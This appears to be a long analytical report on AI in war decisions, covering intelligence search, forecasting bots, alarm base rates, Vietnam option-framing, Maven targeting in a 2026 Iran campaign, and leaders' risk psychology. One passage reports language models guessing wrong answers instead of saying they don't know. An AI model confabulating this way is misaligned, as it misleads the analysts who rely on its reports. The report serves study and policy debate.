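AI could have helped most in 2023 with search. A system with access to the whole archive could have shown any officer who asked that the 2018 outline, the 2022 plan, Hamas's exercises and V.'s warnings were connected. Making this connection requires no insight into Sinwar's intentions. But somebody has to ask, and the system needs access to files that intelligence services often keep separate for secrecy.

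Summaries are riskier because a program that cut Southern Command's 60 pages to one would probably have dropped the page on the ground assault, which the writers had treated as a minor point. Pattern detection has a similar weakness. The only precedent for the SIM cards was a night when no attack came, so a system trained on past data might well have rated them harmless.

*October 7th massacre* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that Roni Numa, the retired general who led the inquiry into Jericho Wall, found that some Israeli units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists. Software can transcribe far more calls than people can listen to, but a specialist who has followed the same speakers for years may notice a code word or hear that a man sounds nervous. It is sensible to use the software to find the calls that specialists should hear, though this saves less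 money than dismissing the specialists.

A language model can also invent facts to fill a gap in the file. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this tendency with factual questions. Its measure is the share of questions a model guessed at instead of declining to answer, out of those it failed to answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

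If an analyst asks 100 questions and the model can answer 60 correctly, the rate applies to the other 40. At 59%, the analyst gets about 24 wrong answers and 16 replies of "I don't know". At 4%, the analyst gets one or two wrong answers and about 38 such replies. The rate does not measure how many questions a model can answer correctly, and a model that guesses often may still give more correct answers than a cautious one. But in intelligence work, an "I don't know" is useful in itself because it shows the service what to collect next.

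### Forecasting

Numerical forecasts would have helped with Elazar's problem. If an assessment had moved from 2% to 8% over the summer of 1973, ministers could have seen the danger growing even while it was still described as "low". AI systems now make such forecasts about as well as skilled people do, at least on public questions.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier. The scale is logarithmic, so a 20-point lead on a question is roughly the difference between giving 61% and giving 50% to the outcome that occurred. A 0.26-point lead is roughly the difference between 50.1% and 50%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.26 points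 or more about 94% of the time.

The choice of bots matters a good deal. Four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. However, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The best systems have several language models research different parts of a question and debate the answer.

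The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another test, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disagrees. It argues that a system that relies on market prices will overreact whenever the market does, and says the company has not found language models equal to its own people in work for clients. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer and admits that its sample is small, but it is right that tournament questions look only a short way ahead.

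A war council should worry more about the kind of question the bots were tested on. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives as typical examples how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Unlike Hamas, which ran a deception campaign against Israel, Tesla was not trying to deceive the forecasters. Developers also improve their bots by testing them repeatedly on past questions with known outcomes. Thousands of these questions are about companies and elections, but very few are about surprise attacks.

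Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that it may now be easier to produce accurate forecasts than to work out how to use them in decisions. Warnings of war illustrate this difficulty.

### What an alarm is worth

Contractors from Silicon Valley worked with US special forces on Raven Sentry, an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. Erskine and Miller cite it as an example of AI already anticipating aggression. According to *How America built an AI tool to predict Taliban attacks*, published in The Economist in 2024, the system looked for conditions that had preceded earlier attacks, including warm weather and dark nights. By October 2020 it was 70% accurate, meaning that when it gave an attack its highest probability, 80–90%, an attack followed 70% of the time. Thomas Spahr, an American colonel who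 wrote about the project, considered this similar to the performance of human analysts, but much faster.

The system was somewhat overconfident, and the 70% figure does not show how many attacks the system missed. The figure also comes from a war in which the Taliban attacked constantly, so the engineers had plenty of past attacks to learn from, and an alarm had a good chance of being right simply because attacks were common.

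Surprise attacks by one state on another are rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose the chance of such an attack in a given month is 1%. A warning system catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 2% of the months without one. In 10,000 such months there would be 100 attacks, and the system would catch 95 of them. It would also raise false alarms in 2% of the other 9,900 months, which is 198. Of 293 alarms, only 95 would be real:

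95 ÷ (95 + 198) = 32%

Most people who hear that a system catches 95% of attacks would expect a far higher figure. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Attacks caught | False alarms | Chance of attack after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 32% |
| 1% | 100% | 2% | 34% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 95% | 2% | 84% |

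Catching every attack would hardly make an alarm more reliable. Halving the false alarms would help more, but an alarm would still be wrong slightly more often than right. The initial chance of an attack matters most, and analysts know least about it. They estimate it from their general picture of the enemy, so an error in that picture, like the conception of 1973, would lead them to misjudge every alarm.

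An alarm that raises the estimated chance of attack from 1% to 32% is important news, yet in the American vocabulary the assessment would only move from "almost no chance" to "unlikely". Whether 32% is enough to act on depends on the action. Cancelling leave and putting reserves on notice is a small burden compared with what Israel suffered in 1973. But if a council struck first at every such alarm, about two in three of its strikes would hit an enemy who was not about to attack.

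A second alarm would help only if it came from independent evidence. If another system of the same quality used different sources and made unrelated errors, alarms from both would raise the chance to about 96%. If both systems read the same reports, the second alarm would add almost nothing. An enemy can also raise the rate of false alarms on purpose by holding exercises near the border until nobody reacts to them.

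In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a collection of policy briefs by Erskine, the nuclear strategy scholar Benjamin Zala advises governments to limit the uses of AI-assisted warning data for reasons like these. He would give priority to uses such as verifying arms control agreements, where inspectors would have time to check for errors.

### Scarce knowledge and an enemy's fear

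In *Tell Me What You Don't Know* (2024), the political scientist Sarah Logan argues that language models would worsen two shortages inherent in intelligence analysis, a shortage of facts (information scarcity) and a shortage of the knowledge needed to interpret them (epistemic scarcity). Private companies hold most of the data for training models and have little commercial reason to share it, so an intelligence service that buys a model can't easily check whether the training text was reliable or whether an outsider tampered with it. The text comes largely from the internet and is mostly in English, so the model may be a poor guide to people who think and plan in another language.

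The first half of this argument doesn't fit 2023 well, because Israel had the plan but misread it. In *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, Robert Dover, a scholar of intelligence, describes the present problem as too much information. An intelligence service can also let a model search its secret files, which makes up for some of what the training text lacks. But Dover agrees with Logan about tampering, and considers even the most sophisticated systems highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries.

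Logan's point about language has become weaker since 2024 but still matters. Telling the Future reports that an AI forecasting agent recently read Ethiopian election results in Amharic without help. But a guarded telephone call in Gaza is much harder to interpret than published results, as the units that gave up Arabic specialists discovered. The deeper difficulty is that an enemy's public statements may be part of the deception. A model given everything Hamas published before October 2023 would have had ample evidence that Hamas wanted calm.

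Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Crisis Decision Making* (2024), they argue that AI could help leaders see that an enemy may be acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused it. They call this ability security dilemma sensibility. Leaders under threat find this hard, but AI feels no anger and can search a long record for signs of the enemy's fear. They do not want AI to replace direct contact between leaders, which they consider essential to trust.

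China's entry into the Korean War is the sort of case Holmes and Wheeler have in mind. Any adviser who had made American officials consider how their advance looked from Beijing would have helped them. Holmes and Wheeler use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983 that alarmed Soviet officials, as their own examples. Their evidence consists of thought experiments, as Erskine's summary makes clear. A real trial on these crises would be hard to arrange because a language model's training text already includes how each one ended.

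The Israeli cases show how the same sympathy can mislead. In 1973 analysts thought Syria had massed its army out of fear, to defend itself. In 2023 analysts thought Sinwar was a pragmatist who wanted to avoid a war. An AI adviser that looked for fear and caution would have found plenty of both in the reports and agreed with the analysts. The same adviser would have been right in Korea. A frightened army and an army about to attack can deploy in much the same way, so a council needs evidence that would distinguish them, such as whether the enemy has brought up the bridging equipment it would need to cross a canal.

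## How military options are drawn up and compared

Military planners draw up the options that a war council chooses between, starting from a political aim that is usually too vague to act on. Suppose a government wants to reopen a strait that an enemy has closed to shipping. The planners ask what would have to change for ships to sail again, such as the enemy losing its missiles or its leaders deciding to stop using them. They note the limits that ministers have set, such as a ban on attacking the enemy's capital, and check which forces, bases and munitions they have. Then they draft several courses of action. The navy could escort tankers or blockade the enemy's ports, the air force could bomb the missile batteries on the coast, and marines could seize the islands in the channel. The planners test each option against the enemy's likely responses, compare losses, time and risk, and send a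 few to ministers with a recommendation.

Before ministers see the list of options, planners drop what the forces can't do, commanders drop what they consider unsound, and officials drop what they expect ministers to refuse. Each cut may be sensible, but ministers see only the options that remain. A negotiated deal might also reopen the strait, but a military headquarters is unlikely to propose one because negotiating is another department's job.

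### The options for Vietnam, 1964–65

American records on Vietnam show this process unusually clearly. In 1964 the United States was supporting South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam, and the South was losing. President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to bomb the North and whether to send American troops to fight.

Domestic politics limited the options early on. A draft plan from 1964, which Teaching American History has published, aimed to put growing pressure on North Vietnam while avoiding military action that would be "difficult to justify to the American public". It also postponed any decision on serious escalation, probably until November or December. The presidential election was on 3 November.

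There was a longer list that October. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes a paper with five options, whose author had tried to include every apparent heresy he could think of. In one, the United States would tolerate talks among the Vietnamese, and in another it would start negotiations itself. Officials did not formally discuss the paper until 7 November, when it went to a working group of the National Security Council. Later that month William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, presented Johnson with three options, which the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House* sets out:

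- **Option A.** Continue as at present, but add reprisals for any further spectacular attacks by the Viet Cong.
- **Option B.** Apply a "hard/fast squeeze", a systematic programme of ever heavier attacks on North Vietnam, with negotiations not an immediate goal.
- **Option C.** Apply a "slow, controlled squeeze", increasing operations against the North gradually in order to bring about negotiations.

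William Bundy called option C complex and sophisticated and said it would need a high degree of control. His brother McGeorge, the national security adviser, told Johnson that working-level officials were already concentrating on one option. The gradual bombing campaign that began early in 1965 closely resembled C.

Option C, the slow squeeze, fell between the other two options and looked moderate next to B, although it meant bombing another country for months. If the list had consisted of withdrawal, the present policy and the slow squeeze, the present policy would have looked moderate and the slow squeeze extreme. Whoever chooses the range of options therefore has some control over which ones look reasonable, even if every option is described accurately.

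According to the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War (*Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*), withdrawal was rejected by the working group "almost without surfacing for consideration" because it conflicted with an earlier presidential directive, which committed the United States to an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. The group also set aside massive involvement, essentially what the military chiefs had recommended, because of its risks and costs. It rejected two fallback positions before it had fully explored them. Because the official aim ruled out withdrawal, officials who wanted to restore that option would have had to challenge the aim itself.

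In January 1965, Bundy (1965), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, told Johnson that he and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, no longer believed in the current policy. They saw two alternatives, quoted in The 60s at 50 (2015): using American military power to "force a change of Communist policy", or negotiating, with the aim of "salvaging what little can be preserved". They leaned towards force, and their wording made negotiation look like the weaker choice, but they asked for both options to be studied and argued out in front of Johnson.

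In July 1965, McNamara offered President Johnson three options (McNamara, 1965, *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*). The United States could withdraw on the best terms available, hold on with about 75,000 troops while its position probably grew weaker, or expand its forces substantially. The 20 July version of his advice added that the terms of withdrawal would almost certainly be humiliating. This time the favoured option came last, but it was the only one McNamara did not describe as some form of defeat.

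It was also the only one without a limit. Vassar's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara’s Memo to President Johnson* lists about 175,000 troops in 1965, perhaps 100,000 more early in 1966, and possibly others after that, depending on developments. At the start of 1965, the country had 23,300 American advisers, according to *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions*.

Johnson did look for alternatives. In the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, he asks whether anyone opposes the memo and whether there is a better course than McNamara's. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had argued for withdrawal in a paper called "Cutting Our Losses". At the meeting he foresaw "a perilous voyage" and doubted that the United States could win, but promised his support if the decision was to go ahead. So Johnson knew of the missing option, withdrawal, but Ball had to defend it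 alone against a plan with troop numbers and dates.

Planners also need to know the government's real aims, which it may not state in public. In 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence, assigned percentages to the American aims, some of which Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online (National Archives Site)* reproduces. He gave 10% to a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese, 20% to keeping their territory out of Chinese hands, and 70% to avoiding a humiliating American defeat. A planner or computer program given only the public aim of protecting South Vietnam would have ranked the options by the wrong measure.

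### The break-even chance

Ministers can compare two options numerically if they are willing to score how good or bad each outcome would be. In the closed strait example, suppose the council is considering a bombing campaign. It scores success at 40 and failure at −100, because failure would mean a longer war with the strait still closed. Holding back would also do some harm, so the council scores it at −10.

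If p is the chance of success, the average value of escalating is:

40p − 100(1 − p) = 140p − 100

Escalation is better than holding back when this exceeds −10:

140p − 100 > −10, so p > 90/140 = 64%

Now an AI system estimates the chance of success at 70%, give or take 15 points. At 70%, escalation is worth −2, which is better than the −10 for holding back. At 85% it is worth +19, but at 55% it is worth −23, and the council should hold back. Because the range includes the break-even point, the estimate alone does not settle whether to escalate.

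A council that trusted 70% as the best single figure, and cared only about the average result, would still escalate, because the possible errors in either direction cancel out. But it would have good reason to ask for more information first. If every value from 55% to 85% is equally likely, there is a 31% probability that the true chance is below the break-even point. Learning the true chance before deciding would be worth about 2 points, a fifth of the loss from holding back altogether. The council should wait if a few more days of reconnaissance would reveal the true chance and the delay would lose less than 2 points.

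The break-even point also depends on the values the council chose.

| Value of success | Cost of failure | Cost of holding back | Break-even chance | Better choice at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 10 | 64% | Escalate |
| 40 | 100 | 0 | 71% | Hold back |
| 40 | 200 | 10 | 79% | Hold back |
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 50% | Escalate |
| 40 | 100 | 30 | 50% | Escalate |

A minister who puts the harm from restraint at zero should reject the campaign, and one who puts it at 10 should accept it, even if both believe the same forecast. The numbers 40, 100 and 10 are political judgements about how many deaths a reopened strait is worth, how much a government should give up to keep its allies' confidence, and whether it minds looking weak. Ministers can use more data to inform these judgements, but they still have to make them.

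In 1965 McNamara's memo made withdrawal from Vietnam look very damaging. The worse withdrawal looks, the lower the chance of success a president needs to justify escalating. Ball was willing to accept some humiliation, so he needed better odds to support escalation. He also thought the odds were worse than McNamara did, but the two men could have agreed on every forecast and still given opposite advice. A program that recommends one option over another also relies on judgments about how bad each outcome would be. If ministers did not supply those judgments, someone else did, perhaps a programmer who needed a default setting.

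Leaving out an option can also change the right answer. Suppose a neutral country could arrange a deal that the council would value at 0, but nobody put it on the list. At 70%, the bombing campaign is worth −2, which is better than holding back but worse than the deal.

### What planning software does

Planning tools can now draft options, test them in simulations and rank targets. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the American armed forces' main AI platform and does some of each. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account of it. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. Image-recognition software marks possible targets, which people then check.

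Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the Maven programme at an American intelligence agency, has said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Palantir has demonstrated this with invented scenarios. In one described by NDTV, its system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity, and the analyst questions a chatbot about it while developing a battle plan.

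A tired staff with a deadline may write three options, whereas an AI model can write thirty, including some that the staff would have been too embarrassed to suggest. But if a planner asks only for ways to attack, the model's list won't include leaving the enemy alone. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot offered different suggestions when given the same questions on another day, for no apparent reason. The model tested dates from 2023 and newer ones are far more capable, but an option can still be missing from a list by chance. Planners can reduce this problem by asking the same question many times and pooling the results.

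A what-if simulation runs a plan many times with different assumptions about weather, losses and the enemy's replies. If the plan is to reopen a strait and it succeeds in 700 of 1,000 runs, the estimated chance of success is 70%. Chance variation between runs makes that estimate uncertain by about 3 points either way, and 100,000 runs would reduce the margin to 0.3. Neither margin covers the possibility that the programmers misjudged how the enemy would react. If the simulated enemy gives up after two weeks of bombing and the real one does not, extra runs repeat the mistake. A wider margin that allows for such mistakes, say 15 points, has to come from people who have considered how wrong the assumptions could be.

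Ranking is the most developed of the three. According to CSIS, in public demonstrations a Maven user picks a target and the system ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it, taking into account time, distance and fuel. These criteria don't cover how the enemy would react, so a headquarters can have an excellent ranking of ways to strike without any analysis of whether it should.

### Maven in the Iran war

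The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Lopez, *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*). CSIS considers this ten times what was possible before the Maven system. The Decoder, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

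Caine credited months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets, so Maven probably did more to coordinate the opening attack than to plan it. Its speed mattered most later, as new targets emerged during the fighting. These made up more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets that American forces eventually hit, according to Caine's figures in LatestLY.

O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the total number of targets reached 13,000 within a month. Official figures put it slightly later. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, reported more than 11,000 targets by 28 March in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). CENTCOM reported more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day, and a ceasefire began the next day.

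Maven used Anthropic's Claude in this effort. CENTCOM used the model to combine intelligence, prioritise targets and run what-if scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post, which cited The Wall Street Journal and other outlets. By then the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that a court filing in June disclosed the use of a version of xAI's Grok as well.

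Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that Maven's users at one point used about 20 billion tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) a day. A Pentagon spokesperson said Maven could draft possible courses of action, but the Pentagon declined to give examples from the war. The public therefore does not know whether any option President Donald Trump considered began as a model's draft.

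The military has a serious case for these tools. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that they had cut the time to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Stanley added that everyone from operators in the field to the president could work from the same display. In a series of exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. The tools also protect crews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites an air force general who said that warnings of Iranian threats now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

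Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that people would always decide what to shoot and when, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports. Leaving that decision to people would keep machines from firing on their own, but it protects less against mistakes, because faster targeting leaves people less time to check. On the first day of the fighting, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 150 people, reportedly because of outdated intelligence.

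The same software could improve the options themselves. CSET, a research institute at Georgetown University, proposes using such tools to plan ammunition supplies and to shorten the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. It found that the main obstacle was getting the data, which often sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Stanley said the war had shown that the Pentagon needed to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Such a picture would help a war council avoid options that would use up its missiles in six weeks when the war might last six months.

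### Did leaders mistake strikes for progress?

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said targeting systems generate as many good targets as possible but do not assess whether more strikes will win the war.

A target list can run out and fill up again, so a president cannot judge from it how close a war is to ending. Public statements support this. Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026) reports that Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared on 4 March that America was "winning decisively". He later cited more than 10,000 targets as he described the campaign as decisive. On 11 March, when American forces had hit 5,500 targets, Trump said there was "practically nothing left to target". They then hit about 7,500 more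 in under four weeks.

Press briefings are weak evidence of what officials believed, though, because officials boast in wartime for many reasons. The military also had better measures of progress. In May Cooper testified that the campaign had damaged or destroyed more than 85% of the industry behind Iran's missiles, drones and navy (CBS News, 2026). This was a reasonable test because Hegseth's announced aims included destroying Iran's missiles, missile production and navy. But Stewart and Chiacu (2026) noted reports that American intelligence believed Iran still had significant capabilities. In June Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded that the United States had achieved none of its goals. That seems too harsh about the navy, since CENTCOM counted more than 155 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed.

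Hegseth did not mention the Strait of Hormuz, the channel through which tankers leave the Gulf, in his aims. By July, reopening it had become the purpose of a new bombing campaign. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Exclusive-US strikes on Iran strengthen Trump's options for new escalation, officials say*, reported that the strikes were also destroying defences that the United States would want removed before any larger operation, which made a larger operation easier to choose.

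After nearly two weeks of daily strikes, Cooper advised stopping. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) gives his reasons, citing two unnamed sources. The strikes had greatly weakened Iran's ability to attack ships, and his forces had mostly exhausted the targets designated for the Hormuz campaign. Newsweek misread this as targets in Iran generally. Cooper said a possible next step was to return to major combat and strike the 20% of Epic Fury's designated targets that American forces had not yet hit. Otherwise, he saw no point in continuing the strikes.

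In 1964, Johnson's officials steered him towards a gradual course, the middle of three options. Cooper instead told Trump that a gradual course had stopped working, which left a pause or a much larger war. Caine separately warned of a shortage of air-defence interceptors. Trump, who had been leaning towards major combat, ordered a pause on 24 July.

Feldstein's claim therefore fits what political leaders said in March much better than what the commander advised in July. The confusion also predates AI. Newsweek notes that an American general in the Korean War and a defence secretary during the war in Afghanistan also talked of running out of targets. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames an old faith in strategic air power, which failed again with AI support. But AI probably makes the mistake easier to sustain, because a small team can now keep the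 target list full. When finding targets took 2,000 people, commanders had to ask which ones were worth the work.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that what matters most is whether anyone checks the results afterwards. In late August CENTCOM drew up another plan for limited strikes around Hormuz, and Hegseth supported it, according to Axios' *Trump weighing limited strikes against Iran to curb Hormuz attacks* (2026). The strikes were meant to stop Iran from rebuilding the radars and missiles it used against ships. Leaders could test such a plan by counting the attacks on shipping in the following weeks rather than the number of targets hit.

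## How leaders and their advisers settle on escalation or restraint

Two leaders can read the same assessment and consider the same options but choose differently, because they have different things to lose and listen to different advisers, some of whom recommend force much more readily than others. Psychologists and political scientists have studied these influences through experiments and the records of past meetings. Reporters have also reconstructed who said what in the weeks before the United States attacked Iran in February 2026.

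### What a leader stands to lose

A sunk cost is a loss that no later decision can undo. Deaths in a war are sunk costs, so strictly speaking, leaders deciding whether to fight on should consider only the further losses and what more fighting would achieve. But they often argue that stopping would betray the dead. George Ball, who wanted Johnson to cut American losses in Vietnam, warned in July 1965 that once the United States had suffered large casualties, it could hardly stop short of its full aims.

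In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to divide a company's research money between two divisions. When a division did badly, students who had chosen it gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited someone else's choice. A leader who started a war may therefore be badly placed to judge whether to stop it. Some arguments that cite past losses are also about future consequences, though. If an enemy would take a withdrawal for weakness and attack again, the leader should consider that risk.

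A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may also lose support at home. In 1994, the political scientist James Fearon called this loss an audience cost and argued that it makes threats more believable, because the enemy can see that backing down would hurt the leader. In his model, this loss grows as a crisis escalates, so a president who could have backed down in the first week with little loss of support may prefer war by the fourth.

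Michael Tomz tested for audience costs, the public disapproval leaders face when they back down from a threat, in 2007 by asking Americans about an imaginary president responding to one foreign country's invasion of another. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president threatened to send troops and then did nothing than when the president stayed out from the start. In 2012, however, Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen historical crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had decided any of them. Real leaders can word a threat vaguely or explain a retreat afterwards, which Tomz's president didn't do.

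Leaders may also keep fighting to stay in office. Suppose that ending a war now would leave the country with a loss of 20. Fighting on offers a 20% chance of a victory worth 50 and an 80% chance of a defeat that costs 80. On average, fighting on is worth:

0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 80 = −54

The country should clearly settle. But suppose voters would keep the prime minister in office only after a victory. Settling then gives the prime minister no chance of staying in office, while fighting on gives a 20% chance. Political scientists call fighting on for this reason "gambling for resurrection".

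Netanyahu was in a similar position in November 2026. His bloc had won only 53 of the 120 Knesset seats in October's election, and he spent weeks seeking Trump's approval for another attack on Iran, according to Infokava's *Netanyahu backed off striking Iran after failing to get Trump's support*, which relays the Associated Press (AP). AP judged that more fighting could help him form an emergency government and stay in office. This possible gain doesn't prove his motive, since he had also pressed for an attack on Iran long before the election. He held back because he lacked the American help he needed to defend Israel against a counterattack.

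### A sure loss or a gamble

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is usually what they have now or what they expected to have. Each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before. People also tend to give too little weight to likely outcomes and too much to unlikely ones. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the size of these tendencies, which makes it possible to calculate the theory's predictions.

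Suppose a president can give up now and lose 50 for certain, or escalate, with a 60% chance of losing 100 and a 40% chance of losing nothing. Escalating loses 60 on average, so it is worse than giving up. In the theory, a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88:

- Losing 50: −2.25 × 50^0.88 = −70.4
- Losing 100: −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5

A loss with probability p gets a weight of p^0.69 ÷ (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69). For a probability of 60%, the weight is 0.518, so the gamble is worth:

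0.518 × −129.5 = −67.1

Because −67.1 is better than −70.4, the theory predicts that the president will escalate.

Both tendencies are needed to produce this result. A president who gave the 60% its full weight would value the gamble at −77.7 and give up. So would a president who used the weight of 0.518 but felt every unit of loss equally, because the gamble would then count as a loss of 51.8 against a certain 50. The factor of 2.25, which makes losses matter more than equal gains, doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies both options. With both tendencies, the theory predicts escalation until the chance of the larger loss reaches about 64%, whereas a president who cared only about the average outcome would stop at 50%.

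The reference point matters even more. Suppose the president has already accepted the loss of 50 and counts from there. Giving up now has a value of 0, and the gamble has become a 40% chance of gaining 50 and a 60% chance of losing another 50. Tversky and Kahneman's figures for gains give the 40% a weight of 0.370 and the gain of 50 a value of 31.3, so the gamble is worth:

0.370 × 31.3 − 0.518 × 70.4 = −24.9

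The president now refuses it by a wide margin, although the final outcomes are the same as before. An adviser can shift the reference point by describing the options differently. When McNamara called withdrawal from Vietnam humiliating, he presented it as a certain loss. Ball's title, "Cutting Our Losses", implied that much of the loss had already happened.

### From the laboratory to a leader

Tversky and Kahneman estimated their numbers from 25 graduate students who chose between imaginary sums of money. There is not much evidence that experienced politicians do better. Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave similar tasks to elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel in 2018. The politicians were more inclined than other people to stick with a failing project, and the wording of a risky choice affected them strongly. Jona Linde and Barbara Vis tested Dutch members of parliament in 2017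 and found that they departed from choosing by average payoff in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did.

These experiments support the general tendency better than they support any prediction about a particular leader. In the example above, the two options differ by only about 3 points, so a president with slightly different numbers would choose the other way. The students also knew the exact odds, while a war council has to estimate them. Nobody can observe a leader's reference point directly. A historian who knows that a president escalated can usually find some loss the president was trying to avoid, so the theory is easier to apply afterwards than beforehand.

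### What advisers add

Hawkishness is a lasting disposition to see force as effective and appropriate. It is hard to study in advisers because a researcher who calls people hawks for recommending a war can't then use their hawkishness to explain the recommendation. The political scientists Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub avoided this problem. They collected records of 2,685 meetings at which American presidents discussed foreign policy between 1947 and 1988, including 791 formal meetings of the National Security Council, and identified 1,134 people who spoke.

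The researchers could not survey the people in these meetings, but earlier surveys had covered other members of the American foreign policy elite during the Cold War. Fifteen of the survey questions measured hawkishness, for example by asking about the use of force to contain communism. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the answers from a person's sex, age, education, party, and military or diplomatic experience, then used it to estimate a score for everyone in the meetings. They corrected for Democrats having been the more hawkish party early in the period. The measure is coarse, because two advisers with the same background get the same score even if they disagree about everything, but it doesn't depend on what anyone recommended.

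The scores predicted what people recommended. Advisers more hawkish than 80% of the group were 72% more likely to call for force or another hostile policy than those more hawkish than only 20%. Hawks talked more about threats and violence, and doves more about diplomacy and the adversary's point of view. Presidents seemed to want the advice, since they asked for information or opinions in about a third of their contributions. Participants disagreed openly in 64% of the meetings the researchers checked for it.

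The researchers also counted 702 hostile and 248 cooperative decisions towards adversaries. They weighted each adviser's hawkishness by how much that adviser spoke. Moving from the most dovish group of advisers to the most hawkish more than tripled the expected number of hostile decisions in a meeting. Moving a quarter of the way along that range would increase it by about a third in the same model. The president's own hawkishness had no clear effect, but with only eight presidents in the sample, this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

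Presidents choose their advisers, so hawkish presidents might appoint hawks but escalate regardless of their advice. Jost and his colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing meetings under the same president. They also found that differences between administrations accounted for only about 4% to 18% of the variation in advisers' hawkishness, far less than they would if hawkish presidents mostly appointed hawks. A president could still invite hawks to meetings when force was already likely, so the researchers controlled for the topics on the agenda, recent military disputes and the number of people from each department.

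These controls don't rule out the possibility that a president had privately decided on force and let the hawks do most of the talking. The best check on this is a separate test that ignored the meetings and looked only at which senior officials belonged to the National Security Council in a given month, whether or not they spoke or attended. The United States was still more likely to enter a military dispute in months when those officials were more hawkish. The advisers weren't assigned at random, but the result makes their influence hard to dismiss. A war council that regularly consulted a language model would need to know the model's disposition for the same reason.

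### Whether a group corrects its members

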